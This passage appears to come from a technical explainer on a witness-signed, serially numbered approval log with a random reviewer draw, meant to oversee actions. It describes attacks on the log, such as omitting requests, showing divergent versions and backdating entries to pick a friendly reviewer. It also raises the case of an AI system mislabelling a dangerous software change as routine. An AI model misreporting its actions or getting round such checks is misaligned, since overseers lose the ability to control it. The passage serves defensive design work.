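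An intruder who controls the logging computer can still omit a request, enter false information or show different people different versions of the log. Serial numbers make a missing entry visible, like the missing record in the Corporate Commercial Bank case. The program that carries out actions should also reject any approval that isn't in the log the witnesses signed, so that an intruder can't bypass the draw by omitting a request. Witnesses can discover conflicting versions by comparing their copies.

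An intruder who also had the VRF key could try a subtler attack by backdating a log entry. They could wait for the beacon value, test different serial numbers for an important request, and log the one that selected a friend as reviewer. The witnesses prevent this by signing the log before the beacon value exists, as long as enough of them are honest and run their own computers.

The log can't show whether the information entered in it was true. If the AI system describes a dangerous software change as routine, the log will preserve that description. The program that registers requests should therefore determine each request's category from the action itself, and the AI system shouldn't be able to modify that program.
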